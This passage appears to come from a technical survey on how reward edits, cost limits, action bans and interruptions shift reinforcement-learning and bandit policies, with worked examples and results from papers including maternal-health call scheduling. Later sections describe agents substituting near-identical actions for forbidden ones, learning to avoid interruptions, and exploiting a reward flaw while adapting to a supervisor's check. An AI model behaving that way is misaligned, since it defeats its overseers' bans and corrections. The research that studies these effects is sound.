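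Neither result requires a tie between optimal actions. A model that gets no reward for following instructions may stop following them as it gets better at what is rewarded, and a big enough penalty can change a policy however large the action gap was. Xu proved that arbitrarily small reward changes can switch an optimal policy at a tie, but he acknowledges that his theory lacks systematic empirical validation. How often it explains the behaviour of trained language models remains unknown.

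### Policies as corners, rewards as directions

There is a geometric way to see why policies jump. The occupancy measure turns each policy into a list of numbers, one for each state and action, and so into a point in space. Müller and Cayci set out the conditions that such a list must meet. No frequency can be negative, and for every state s,

Σ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) σ(s) + γ Σ P(s′, a′, s) μ(s′, a′),

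where the first sum is over actions and the second over all earlier states and actions. In other words, the agent must act in a state exactly as often as it arrives there. These conditions are linear, so the possible points fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners like a cut gem. Every corner belongs to a policy that doesn't randomise.

Since the rewards act as weights on these frequencies, a reward function is a direction in this space, and the best policy is the point furthest in that direction. In the example, with every run starting from S, the polytope is a triangle. The table leaves out the factor 1 − γ to match the values used so far.

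| Corner | Frequency of "fast", "careful", B | Original score | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then "fast" | 0.9, 0, 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Left, then "careful" | 0, 0.9, 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Right | 0, 0, 0.9 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

As the designer lowers the reward for "fast", the direction turns, but "left, then fast" remains the furthest corner until the reward reaches 8. At that point the direction is at right angles to the edge between this corner and "right", so all the points on the edge, which are random mixtures of the two policies, score the same. Lowering the reward any further makes "right" the only best corner. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows the same thing in a problem with two states and two actions, where the optimal policy jumps to a different corner once the angle between the true and substitute rewards passes a critical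 value.

The size of a reward change is a poor guide to its effect. Doubling every reward changes no choices, because the reward vector still points in the same direction, yet the bound on Q would be very large.

The triangle leaves out a distinction needed to predict spillover. An agent that goes right never reaches A, so policies that go right share one corner whether they would be fast or careful at A. Giving every state some chance of being the starting state separates these policies without changing which actions are best, since A*(s) does not depend on where the agent starts.

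### Reward regions

The designer can also work out all the rewards under which the current policy remains optimal. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, did this for designers who are unsure what the rewards should be. Let V^π(s) be the value of state s under a fixed policy π. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every state s and action a,

R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s, π(s), s′) V^π(s′) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V^π(s′).

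With the policy and transitions fixed, V^π is a weighted sum of rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality in the rewards. Together they mark out a region with flat sides. The original policy in the example goes left at S, chooses "fast" in A and takes the 9.05 at C. It stays optimal as long as

- "fast" pays at least as much as B (from state S);
- "fast" pays at least as much as "careful" (from state A);
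- 0.9 times the reward for "fast" is at most 9.05 (from state C).

Each inequality applies to one state, so the policy changes first in the state whose inequality fails first. As the reward for "fast" falls from 10, the inequality for S fails below 8 and the one for A fails below 6. The designer could therefore have predicted that the unwanted change in S would come before the wanted change in A.

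Once the rewards are outside the region, the old policy's inequalities no longer identify every change. With the bonus of 10.1 for "careful", only the inequality for A fails, yet the choice at C changes too. Predicting the change at C requires the new policy's inequalities, which hold only if 0.9 times the reward for "careful" is at most 9.05. The reward must therefore be more than 10 to change the choice at A, but no more than about 10.056 to keep the choice at C the same. A reward of 10.05 would have changed A without changing C.

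Standard linear programming software reports how far each reward can move before the solution changes, but Oh and Kim point out that it treats the rewards one at a time. When several rewards change together, the full set of inequalities is needed. Checking one policy takes little computation because there is at most one inequality for each state and action. Mapping every region is much harder because there may be as many regions as policies, which for 64 states and 5 actions is more than 10^44. In Oh and Kim's random problems of that size, far fewer policies were optimal for some reward function, with an average of about 1,250 when the rewards could vary along three dimensions and about 10,700 when they could vary along four.

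### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in how much the designer has to know.

| Method | What the designer must know | What the designer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Action-gap test | Old Q values, discount factor, largest reward change | Some states that cannot change |
| State-by-state bound | The same, plus the transitions and where each reward changes | More states that cannot change |
| Inequalities | Transitions, old policy, new rewards | Whether the old policy is still optimal |
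| Solving again | Transitions and all the new rewards | Every state where A*(s) changes |

If the model is small enough to solve, the obvious choice for a single planned edit is to solve the model again. The designer computes A*(s) before and after the edit and lists the states where it differs. The comparison needs a small tolerance because rounding can give equally good actions slightly different values.

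Solving again is less informative when the designer is still choosing an edit and tries several values. *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry* (2024) gives an example from cost-effectiveness analysis. Testing a grid of values showed only that the result changed somewhere between 0.7 and 0.8, whereas exact algebra put the boundary very close to 0.7. That model had no actions to choose between, but a designer searching for the point at which a policy switches has the same problem, and inequalities give that point directly.

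These predictions depend on the transition model. The forest owner cut early if the chance of woodpeckers arriving was above one in eight. A regulator who thought the chance was 10% would have solved the model correctly, found that waiting was worth 92 and cutting 90, and predicted no spillover. If the true chance was 15%, waiting was worth only 88, so the owner would have cut early. Leaving out a transition is worse. A regulator whose model did not let birds spread to new land would have found no connection between occupied and empty land, and could not have detected the mistake from the output.

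The bound δ/(1 − γ) holds for any transitions, so such errors do not affect it, but the action gaps that the designer compares with it may be wrong. Lecarpentier and colleagues show how to widen their state-by-state bound to allow for error. If ε is the total error in the probabilities that follow an action, their method works only when γ(1 + ε) < 1. The model must therefore be more accurate when the agent looks further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, ε must be below about 0.11, and with 0.99, it must be below about 0.01.

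A small change in reward can also abruptly change a policy designed for the worst case. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020) covers the decision to move hospital patients into intensive care early, using policies that do best under the least favourable plausible transitions. Raising one reward from 240 to 260 moved the best such policy's threshold from 8 to 4, which changed the decision for every patient between the two thresholds. The least favourable transitions can also change with the rewards, so a designer needs to recompute them after each edit.

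To predict what a planning agent will do, a designer also needs to know the agent's own model of the world, because the agent acts on that model. If the agent's model is wrong, a designer with a perfect model will correctly predict what the agent should do but may still fail to predict its actual behaviour.

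## Bandit models: separate decisions and shared budgets

In the earlier example, a penalty on fast work made the agent go to B because its choice at S determined whether it would reach A. In a contextual bandit, the agent also sees a state, picks an action and receives a reward, but its action doesn't affect which state comes next. A website that picks an advertisement for each visitor is roughly in this position, as long as the advertisement doesn't affect who visits next.

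Spillover through transitions then disappears. Every action in s leads to the same probabilities P(s, s′) for the next state, so

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, s′) V(s′),

and only the first term differs between actions. A reward edit in another state may change the second term, but it then moves every Q in s by the same amount. The order of the actions and the gaps between them stay the same. The agent also visits each state as often as before, because no policy can influence the visits.

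Designing rewards becomes simple too. Banihashem and colleagues call such problems "special" MDPs and show that the designer can treat each state alone. They look for the smallest change in rewards, measured as the straight-line distance between the old and new lists of rewards, that makes the agent take one chosen admissible action in each state. The cheapest action to promote is the admissible one with the highest original reward. The designer raises its reward to x + m and cuts any other reward above x down to x. The margin m is ε/μ(s), where ε is the amount by which the agent's score may fall short of the best and μ(s) is how often state s occurs. Rare states need a larger margin because a wrong choice there costs the agent little. The level x is the one at which

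total of the cuts = size of the raise.

As x goes up, the cuts shrink and the raise grows, so there is only one solution and a computer can find it quickly. For example, suppose the rewards are 10 for "fast", 6 for "careful" and 1 for "idle", with only "careful" admissible and a margin of 0.2. Then x is 7.9, so the designer cuts "fast" to 7.9, raises "careful" to 8.1 and leaves "idle" alone. The designer doesn't need to check any other state, whereas in general MDPs even approximating the smallest change is computationally hard.

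### How a budget links separate decisions

A limit on resources can connect decisions that have no other link. Suppose a programme can help two of three people, who would gain 5, 4 and 3 from help. It helps the first two, for a total gain of 9. A manager who worries about the third person then doubles the weight on that person's gain, which now counts as 6. The programme now helps the first and third people, and the second loses help even though the weight on their gain hasn't changed. The total unweighted gain falls to 8.

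The link works like a price. Imagine that the programme helps everyone whose weighted gain is above some price, set so that exactly two people qualify. At first any price between 3 and 4 will do. After the change, the price has to be between 4 and 5, and the second person's gain of 4 is no longer enough. The manager's change reaches other people only through this price, much as an edit in state A reaches other states only through V(A). (Prices of this kind also appear in MDPs with limits on expected cost.)

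The direction is again predictable, because giving one person more weight can raise the price but cannot lower it. Other people can therefore lose help but not gain it, and at most one of them loses it in a single round. A weight below 4/3 would have changed nothing, because the third person's gain would still have counted for less than 4. With three places, no positive weight would have changed anything.

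Whether this is spillover depends on how we define the states. If the whole programme is one MDP, each state describes all three people, and the manager has changed the rewards for a decision that includes the second person. If each person has a separate MDP, the second person's state is unspecified, and the action there has switched from "help" to "don't help". Managers usually think about individuals rather than combinations of people, so the second description is closer to what they would want to know.

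### Restless bandits and the Whittle index

Most of the evidence on budget coupling comes from one health programme, in which the Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22% drop out within three months, and health workers can phone only a few of the others each week to encourage them to keep listening. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, a system that chose whom to phone. It went into use in April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers.

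SAHELI models the problem as a restless bandit. Each mother is an "arm" with her own small MDP, and "restless" means that an arm can change state even when the planner leaves it alone. A mother is "engaging" in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise. The planner gets a reward of 1 for each mother who is engaging and 0 for each who isn't, and it can call at most K mothers a week. One mother's behaviour doesn't affect another's, so only the limit on calls links them.

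Finding the best plan for thousands of arms is computationally intractable in general, so planners use a rule of thumb that Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. It relies on a hypothetical subsidy that the planner receives in every week it does not call a particular mother. The Whittle index of her current state is the subsidy at which calling and not calling her are equally good. It measures the value of a call, including its effect on later weeks. The planner calls the K mothers with the highest indices.

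Suppose a mother has a 70% chance of engaging next week if she gets a call and a 20% chance if she doesn't, whatever she did this week. With a discount factor of 0.9, her index is 0.9 times the gain from a call, or 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If a call would add 40 percentage points for a second mother and 30 for a third, their indices are 0.36 and 0.27. A planner who can make two calls would therefore call the first two mothers. Doubling the reward for the third mother's engagement raises her index to 0.54, so she gets a call and the second mother loses hers.

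The definition implies that multiplying all of a mother's rewards by a positive number multiplies her index by that number, and that adding the same amount to her reward in both states leaves it unchanged. With two states, her index is therefore the difference between her two rewards, times a factor that depends only on her transitions and the discount factor.

Changing the reward for one mother doesn't change anyone else's index, but it can change their rank. A mother who loses a call as a result may stop listening, which may raise her index and put her ahead of someone else in later weeks.

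The trials suggest that well-chosen calls help keep mothers engaged, and therefore that losing a call matters. Over seven weeks with 23,003 mothers, index-based calling reduced the cumulative fall in engagement by 32% compared with no calls. Calling mothers in rotation reduced it by 5%, which was not statistically significant. In a later trial with 9,000 mothers, the same kind of index policy reduced the fall by only 10%, while a version trained directly on the quality of its decisions reduced it by 31%.

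### Requests in words and their unintended shifts

Health workers may want to favour certain groups, but few of them can write a reward function. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a language model to translate their requests into reward functions. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) examined how such a translation affects people the request doesn't mention.

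They simulated 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks, using ARMMAN's data on income, education, age and past listening. Real calls were too rare to give reliable estimates of their effects, so the researchers generated the effects artificially. They made three datasets, which differed in how strongly each feature influenced the benefit of a call, and drew five problems from each. Six requests were to prioritize mothers with a high or low value of one feature, such as low income. Another twelve combined two features.

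For each request, Google's Gemini Pro wrote four short reward functions in Python. The researchers simulated the calls that each function would produce and gave Gemini the resulting amount of listening at each level of income, education and age. Gemini picked the best function, which it then used as an example for writing the next four. After five rounds there were 20 candidates. Some can be plainly wrong. In one printed example, Gemini was asked to focus on young mothers but wrote a reward for mothers whose schooling had ended between grades 6 and 9.

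Even a correct translation of a request can have unintended effects. When the request was to prioritise mothers with low income, listening rose among them as intended, but it fell among highly educated mothers. Because the budget was limited, other mothers had to lose calls, and the correlation between income and education helped determine which ones did. Suppose 20 calls move from higher-income to low-income mothers, and that 70% of the first group and 20% of the second have finished school. Mothers who have finished school would then lose about 14 calls and gain about 4, a net loss of about 10. If the two percentages were equal, their gains and losses would cancel out.

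Verma, Boehmer and colleagues measured these shifts by comparing how listening was distributed across the levels of each unmentioned feature before and after the change. They used the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. If a tenth of all listening moves up by one education level, and neighbouring levels are one unit apart, the distance is 0.1. The measure compares groups rather than individuals, so it would be zero if calls moved from one graduate to another who benefited equally. It is also calculated from listening rather than calls, so in MDP terms it detects changes in how often states are visited rather than changes in actions.

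In their remedy, a separate program called the adjudicator makes the final choice instead of the language model. It treats each part of the request as a voter and each of the 20 reward functions as a candidate, then simulates every candidate and scores it for each voter. The user decides how to combine the scores: by their sum, by their product, or by the lowest score, which protects the least satisfied voter. The user can also add voters, such as "do not change the distribution for education". If every score is within a factor α of its true value, the winner's combined score is at most a fraction 1 − α² below the best available, or 19% when α is 0.9.

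The table gives averages over all 18 requests on the ARMMAN-based data. The adjudicator used the sum of the scores.

| Who chooses the reward function | Instructions | Gain for favoured groups (summed % change) | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Priorities only | 6.8 | 0.302 |
| Language model | Priorities, and avoid shifts | −0.3 | 0.276 |
| Adjudicator | Priorities only | 13.1 | 0.316 |
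| Adjudicator | Priorities, and avoid shifts | 15.4 | 0.099 |

Asking the language model to avoid shifts hardly reduced them and wiped out the gain for the favoured groups. The adjudicator cut the shift by about two-thirds when it included voters against shifts, but without those voters it did no better than the language model. Optimising the stated priorities better therefore did not protect the unmentioned features.

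The favoured groups gained more when the adjudicator also had to prevent shifts, which is odd. If the adjudicator's scores had matched the final measure of success, adding a goal could not have improved its choice from the same candidates. The scores came from reward functions that the language model had written for each priority, so they were probably imperfect.

Groups named in a request can also lose. When a request named two groups, the language model's choice left the group that fared worse an average of 5.3% below its default level of listening, while the adjudicator's choice left it 2.2% above. These results all come from simulations with invented call effects. They show that such shifts can occur and that a selection step can reduce them, but not how large the shifts would be among real mothers.

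Later work has focused on writing better rewards. Verma, Nguyen and colleagues, in *PRIORITY2REWARD*, turned the approach into an application for health workers. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, fine-tuned a language model for the task and pointed out that one can judge a reward function only by the policy it produces.

Xiong and Tambe (2026) object in *VORTEX* that earlier methods replace a carefully chosen reward without guaranteeing that performance on it is preserved. Their method keeps the original reward and adds a term that a language model writes and then revises based on the results. In a simulation with 800 mothers and 400 calls per round, a request to favour low-income mothers raised their share of calls from 22% to 75%. Total reward fell under all six preferences they tried.

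The formula in *VORTEX* makes the extra term depend only on a mother's features. Such a term would add the same total under every policy and so wouldn't affect the choice between them. In practice it must therefore apply only under some condition, presumably when a mother receives a call. A bonus for each call raises her index by exactly the size of the bonus, even if a call would have no effect on her listening. Doubling her reward for listening, by contrast, doesn't change her priority if calls don't help her. Call bonuses can therefore displace people who would have benefited more.

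### Learning rewards from corrected records

*IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) starts from a complaint by ARMMAN's staff that the planner gave similar priority to mothers at very different levels of risk. ARMMAN scores risk from 0 to 3, with one point each for low education, low income and not owning a phone. Low-risk mothers have other sources of help, so calls to them achieve less.

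Their method, WHIRL, learns rewards from examples of good decisions. No expert could plan calls for 2,127 mothers by hand, so the expert gives one general instruction, here to move calls from risk groups 0 and 1 to groups 2 and 3. WHIRL rewrites ten weeks of past records to match, choosing at random which eligible mothers gain calls and which lose them. It then adjusts each mother's rewards until the index policy would likely produce the rewritten records.

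In simulations of the next ten weeks, calls and listening rose in the high-risk groups and fell in the low-risk ones. The loss to low-risk mothers was part of the instruction, so it was not spillover. But how the calls were shared within the high-risk groups depended heavily on the reward. Jain and colleagues also tried a handmade reward that gave low-risk mothers 0.3 in both states and high-risk mothers the usual 0 and 1. This reward left 388 of the 597 high-risk mothers with no chance of a call, compared with 7 under the learned rewards.

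The two rules for the index explain much of this. Equal rewards in both states give every low-risk mother an index of zero. High-risk mothers all have the same rewards, so their indices differ only because of their transitions, and the 71 weekly calls keep going to those whom a call would help most. The learned rewards can differ between mothers, so they can spread the calls more evenly. The comparison doesn't show how many of the 388 had a chance of a call under the original rewards, so we can't tell from it how many lost that chance.

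A second experiment had an unexpected effect within individual arms. A mother's state recorded whether she had listened in each of the last three weeks, from earliest to latest, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The expert wanted to move calls to states 000, 100 and 010 from the other five, but calls in 110 increased. A mother in 110 who misses another week moves to 100, and Jain and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards made 100 a state to avoid, which made calling her in 110 worthwhile.

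The instruction listed 110 among the states that should lose calls, so the rise there was a failure of steering in a specified state, although the paper describes it as something the instruction did not specify. The mechanism is still the one that causes spillover in any MDP. Visitation also changed. Mothers were in 001 more often because more calls in 000 led more of them to start listening again.

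### When the reward omits something

A group that a request doesn't mention may still count in the reward. If the reward is "listening, doubled for low income", higher-income mothers keep their old indices and only drop in the ranking, but if it is "listening, only for low income", their indices fall to zero. A theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) concerns the second case, in which the reward omits something that people value.

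In their model, the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and a robot optimises a substitute reward that depends on only some of them. They assume that

- the person's utility and the substitute reward are continuous, and each rises strictly with every attribute it includes;
- a state is feasible if C ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that rises strictly with every attribute, so lowering any attribute frees room to raise another;
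- each attribute has a minimum.

The theorem states that if the robot's optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed room to raise an attribute in its reward. That would increase the reward, so the optimisation could not have settled there.

Reaching the minimum is not necessarily disastrous, but a second theorem gives two conditions under which the person's utility ends up below any given level. First, for every utility level, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set, which roughly means that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Second, the minimum of an omitted attribute must be low enough.

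Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose none can fall below zero and they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. A robot that maximises the sum of the first two may at first raise utility, which is 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But it finishes with the first two at about 7.07 each and the others at zero, which reduces utility to about 14.1.

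The result depends heavily on the assumption about C. If unhappy communities drove users away and reduced advertising revenue, lowering well-being would not allow more revenue, and the robot might have reason to protect an attribute its reward omits. The theorem also does not apply directly to phone calls, which a mother either receives or doesn't. The same reasoning still predicts that a mother whose listening adds nothing to the reward will get a call only if one is left over. How much she loses depends on the minimum, and for ARMMAN's mothers the loss is fairly mild because they still receive the automated messages.

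### Telling the causes apart

Shared budgets, correlated features and transitions within an arm can all affect the same programme, and totals by group do not distinguish their effects. A designer with a simulator can test for each one.

| Cause | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | A mother keeps the same index but loses her call to someone whose index has risen | Allow enough calls for everyone and see whether the loss disappears |
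| Correlated features | Educated mothers lose calls because many of them have higher incomes | Compare mothers with the same income but different education |
| Transitions within an arm | A new reward in one state changes the index in another | Recompute one mother's index with nobody else in the model |

The test for correlation can mislead, because education may also affect how much a call helps, as it did in some of the datasets in *Balancing Act*. Among higher-income mothers, those with the lowest indices lose their calls first. If calls help educated mothers least, educated mothers will lose more calls than others with the same income, even if income and education are unrelated.

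## Constraints, forbidden actions and interruptions

A designer can also steer an agent without changing its task reward, by limiting the cost it may incur, forbidding some of its actions, or interrupting it to override its actions. All three can change the agent's behaviour in other states. A limit on cost does this by acting as a penalty on each unit of cost, and a ban does it by lowering the value of the state where it applies. Whether an override does it depends on how the agent learns.

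### Limits on cost

A constrained MDP gives each action a cost C(s, a) as well as a reward. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the best policy as the one with the highest expected total reward, J_R(π), among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit d:

J_C(π) ≤ d.

A common way to solve the problem is to combine reward and cost in one function, called the Lagrangian:

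L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

The agent looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible, while the algorithm looks for the multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, that makes L as small as possible. For any fixed λ, the agent faces an ordinary MDP in which the reward is

R(s, a) − λ C(s, a).

The multiplier is therefore a penalty per unit of cost, and it is the same in every state. The algorithm raises the multiplier while the agent's cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below it.

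Suppose each episode starts at random in one of three rooms with no doors between them. In each room the agent can perform one optional act or do nothing. The table shows how much each act adds to the expected totals per episode if the agent always performs it. The limit on expected cost is 3.

| Act | Reward | Old cost | New cost | Reward minus new cost at a price of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
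| Second | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 8 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

With the old costs, all three acts together cost 3, which is exactly the budget, so the agent performs them all and the price can be zero. The designer then assigns the third act a cost of 1. All three acts would now cost 4, so the agent has to save one unit. The third act earns 8 per unit of cost, the second earns 5 and the first earns 3, so the agent saves on the first. That act costs 2, so the agent performs it half the time. The expected reward falls from 19 to 16, and the price is 3 because one more unit of budget would restore the lost 3.

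After the designer changes the cost of the third act, the agent still performs that act every time. Its behaviour changes only in the first room, from which it can never reach the third. A reward edit in an ordinary MDP could not do this, because such an edit affects only states from which the agent can reach the edited one. The price links the rooms, just as the limited number of phone calls linked the mothers in the health programme. At a price of 3, performing the first act and skipping it are equally good, so the set of best actions in the first room has grown and the room counts as affected.

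An agent that cannot randomise would react differently. It would do best to drop the second act, which leaves a cost of 3 and a reward of 14, whereas dropping the first would leave a reward of 13. The designer therefore needs to know what kinds of policy the agent may use before predicting in which room its behaviour will change.

The half-and-half answer is typical. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) cites a well-known result that a finite MDP with one constraint has an optimal policy that randomly mixes two deterministic ones. *Age Minimization with Energy and Distortion Constraints* (2023) proves, for its own model, that the two policies differ in at most one state. The geometry of occupancy measures suggests why. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) writes the problem as a linear program in which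 the limit is one more linear inequality. This inequality cuts the polytope of possible policies and creates new corners along its old edges, where two deterministic policies mix. In the example, the two policies are "perform all three acts", which costs 4, and "perform the second and third", which costs 2.

Training may not settle on the mixture. If the penalty is slightly below 3, a strict optimiser always performs the first act and exceeds the limit, which raises the penalty. If the penalty is slightly above 3, the optimiser never performs the act, and the penalty falls again. The final policy may then depend on when training stops.

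A constraint can even make an agent's choice depend on a place it knows it will never visit. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, discuss an example by Haviv. From its starting state, the agent has an even chance of entering region 1, where it earns nothing, or reaching a state y. At y it chooses between region 2, which pays $10 per step, and region 3, which pays $20. It can never leave a region. On average, it may spend at most 12.5% of its time in certain bad states, which take up 20% of its time in region 1 and 10% in region 3. Choosing region 3 would bring the average to 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%, so the agent has to choose region 2. An agent that started at y would choose region 3, because 10% is within the limit.

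If the bad states took up only 15% of the time in region 1, the average with region 3 would be exactly 12.5%, so the agent could choose region 3. A change in region 1 can therefore alter the choice at y, even though an agent at y can no longer enter region 1. Haviv saw this as a fault in the form of the constraint. Chong and colleagues reply that the policy is still optimal at y for a modified problem, because region 1 has used up part of the allowance and left only 5% for y. But they find the concern legitimate and conclude that constraints should apply only to things the agent controls, and the agent has no choices to make in region 1. Giving each place its own limit would avoid the problem. If the third act in the earlier example had its own limit, a change in its cost would not affect the first room.

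The main attraction of constraints is that the designer does not have to guess how large each penalty should be. Roy and colleagues tested such guesses on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying out of lava 99% of the time. They tried seven sizes of penalty for each requirement, and only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and did the task well. When they added a third requirement, not running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations did. They therefore let the designer specify how often a behaviour may occur and had the algorithm find the penalties. However, a limit on how often the agent enters lava does not control where it does so. The agent will enter lava where doing so gains the most reward, and a tighter limit will first change its behaviour where entering lava gains the least.

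### Forbidden actions

Forbidding an action in a state removes it from the choices that determine that state's value. If the action was not among the best, nothing changes. If it was the only best action, the state's value falls by at least the action gap, and by exactly that amount if the agent cannot return to the state.

In the example of fast and careful work, forbidding "fast" in A makes the agent at S go to B, as the penalty did. Now suppose A also offers a third action, "rushed", which is almost the same as "fast" and gives a reward of 9.5. After the ban, V(A) is still 9.5, and going left from S is worth 8.55, more than the 7.2 from going right, so the agent still goes to A but does rushed work there. Any substitute with a reward above 8 would have this effect. A close substitute prevents spillover at S, but only because it largely defeats the purpose of the ban. If the designer forbids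 "rushed" too, the agent goes to B.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that designers should expect such substitutes. In its main example, an AI pursues human happiness, and its programmers penalise it for giving people heroin. The AI turns to cocaine, then to new drugs that are not on the list, and then to paying people to administer heroin. An agent that chooses actions for their consequences will tend to replace a forbidden action with one that has similar consequences. According to the article, this is likely to recur when there are too many alternatives to check and the designer cannot fully describe what is valuable. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a designer who forbids the centre square can check that none of the other eight plays the same role.

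Paul Christiano largely agreed, but saw this as a reason to reject the whole approach. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximises a goal minus a list of improvised penalties, because such a design seemed bound to fail. His reply concerns how people will build advanced AI, and does not help a designer who already has an optimiser and wants to forbid something.

Designers often enforce a ban with a penalty, but a fixed penalty may not be enough. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, present SAILR, a method in which a backup policy takes over when the agent proposes an action that is too unsafe. The agent is trained as if the episode had ended there with a penalty. They prove that if every state with a forbidden action also has a permitted one, any penalty above zero makes an optimal agent avoid all forbidden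 actions. Rewards in their model are never negative, so the agent always does better by choosing a permitted action than by taking the penalty.

If every action in some state is forbidden, the rewards an agent collects on the way there can outweigh the penalty for taking a forbidden action. In one example, the agent chooses between a path worth 0 and a path that pays 1 immediately, then leads to such a state. If the penalty p comes one step later, the second path is worth 1 − γp, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the agent takes that path unless p is at least 1.11. If the forbidden state is 50 steps away, p must be at least 194. Any fixed penalty is too small if the path is long enough, and very large penalties make learning unstable.

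Wagener and colleagues saw what may be the same problem in a simulated running robot that had to keep part of its body within a certain range of heights. A rule that looked one step ahead prevented every violation during training, but the trained robot was consistently unsafe once they removed the rule. They suspect that the rule was sometimes triggered when the robot had no permitted action left. With a rule that planned 16 steps ahead, the robot stayed safe after training. Larger penalties also made robots trained with the one-step rule safer, which fits this explanation. A designer may therefore need to forbid an earlier action, while the agent still has an alternative.

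### Interruptions

Interrupting an agent may change what it learns, even though its reward function and list of actions stay the same. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), imagine a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If each trip counts as one task, going out earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although the operator only meant to protect it from the rain.

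"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of a feature of the environment. When the operator interrupts, the agent follows a separate interruption policy, such as "stop". A learning method is safely interruptible if the policy it learns still converges to the one that would be best without interruptions. At first the agent must sometimes disregard the interruption signal so that it can explore, but the probability that it obeys rises towards 1.

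Whether a method meets this definition can depend on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard model-free methods. After each step, they move their estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) over all a′,

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

If the operator overrides the next action, Sarsa updates with the value of the override, while Q-learning updates with the value of the action the agent would have preferred. Orseau and Armstrong show the effect in a model with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9, or earn 1 and move to the second. There it can earn another 1, but at least half the time the operator interrupts and the agent earns 0. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions and at most 1.75 with them, while always staying is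 worth 1.8. Sarsa therefore learns to stay and Q-learning learns to move.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action it took. They also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. They offer this agent as a counterexample to the claim that a highly intelligent agent must resist being shut down. They leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safely interruptible as easily.

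### Overrides and learning algorithms

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this to overrides of any kind. Their modified-action MDP adds one function to an ordinary MDP:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π.

Without overrides, this is the probability that π gives to a. Because the function can depend on the whole policy, it can describe a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in one state before letting it act in another. It can also describe damaged motors or a ban on certain actions.

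In an ordinary MDP, several objectives lead to the same optimal policies. Langlois and Everitt prove that this is no longer true when something can override the agent.

| Objective | How it values an action | Algorithm | Takes overrides into account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | It scores whole policies by the reward they actually earn | Evolution strategies | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | It assumes the best action comes next | Q-learning | No |
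| Virtual policy value | It assumes the agent's own policy picks the next action | Virtual Sarsa | No |
| Empirical policy value | It uses the action actually executed next | Empirical Sarsa | Only for later steps |

Evolution strategies try variations of a policy and keep those that score well. The two versions of Sarsa differ only in how they choose the next action used in the target. The equations for the empirical policy value sometimes have no solution, but when a solution exists, Empirical Sarsa converges to it if the agent keeps trying every action.

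To compare the algorithms, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. A tenth of the time, it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can complete the task honestly, for a reward of 0 in simulation or 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward, for 1 in simulation or 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, with a penalty of 3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result. The last column follows from these rewards, and the first row shows the best policy without a supervisor.

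| | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | 2.8 |
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit (overridden) | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit (overridden) | 0.6 |
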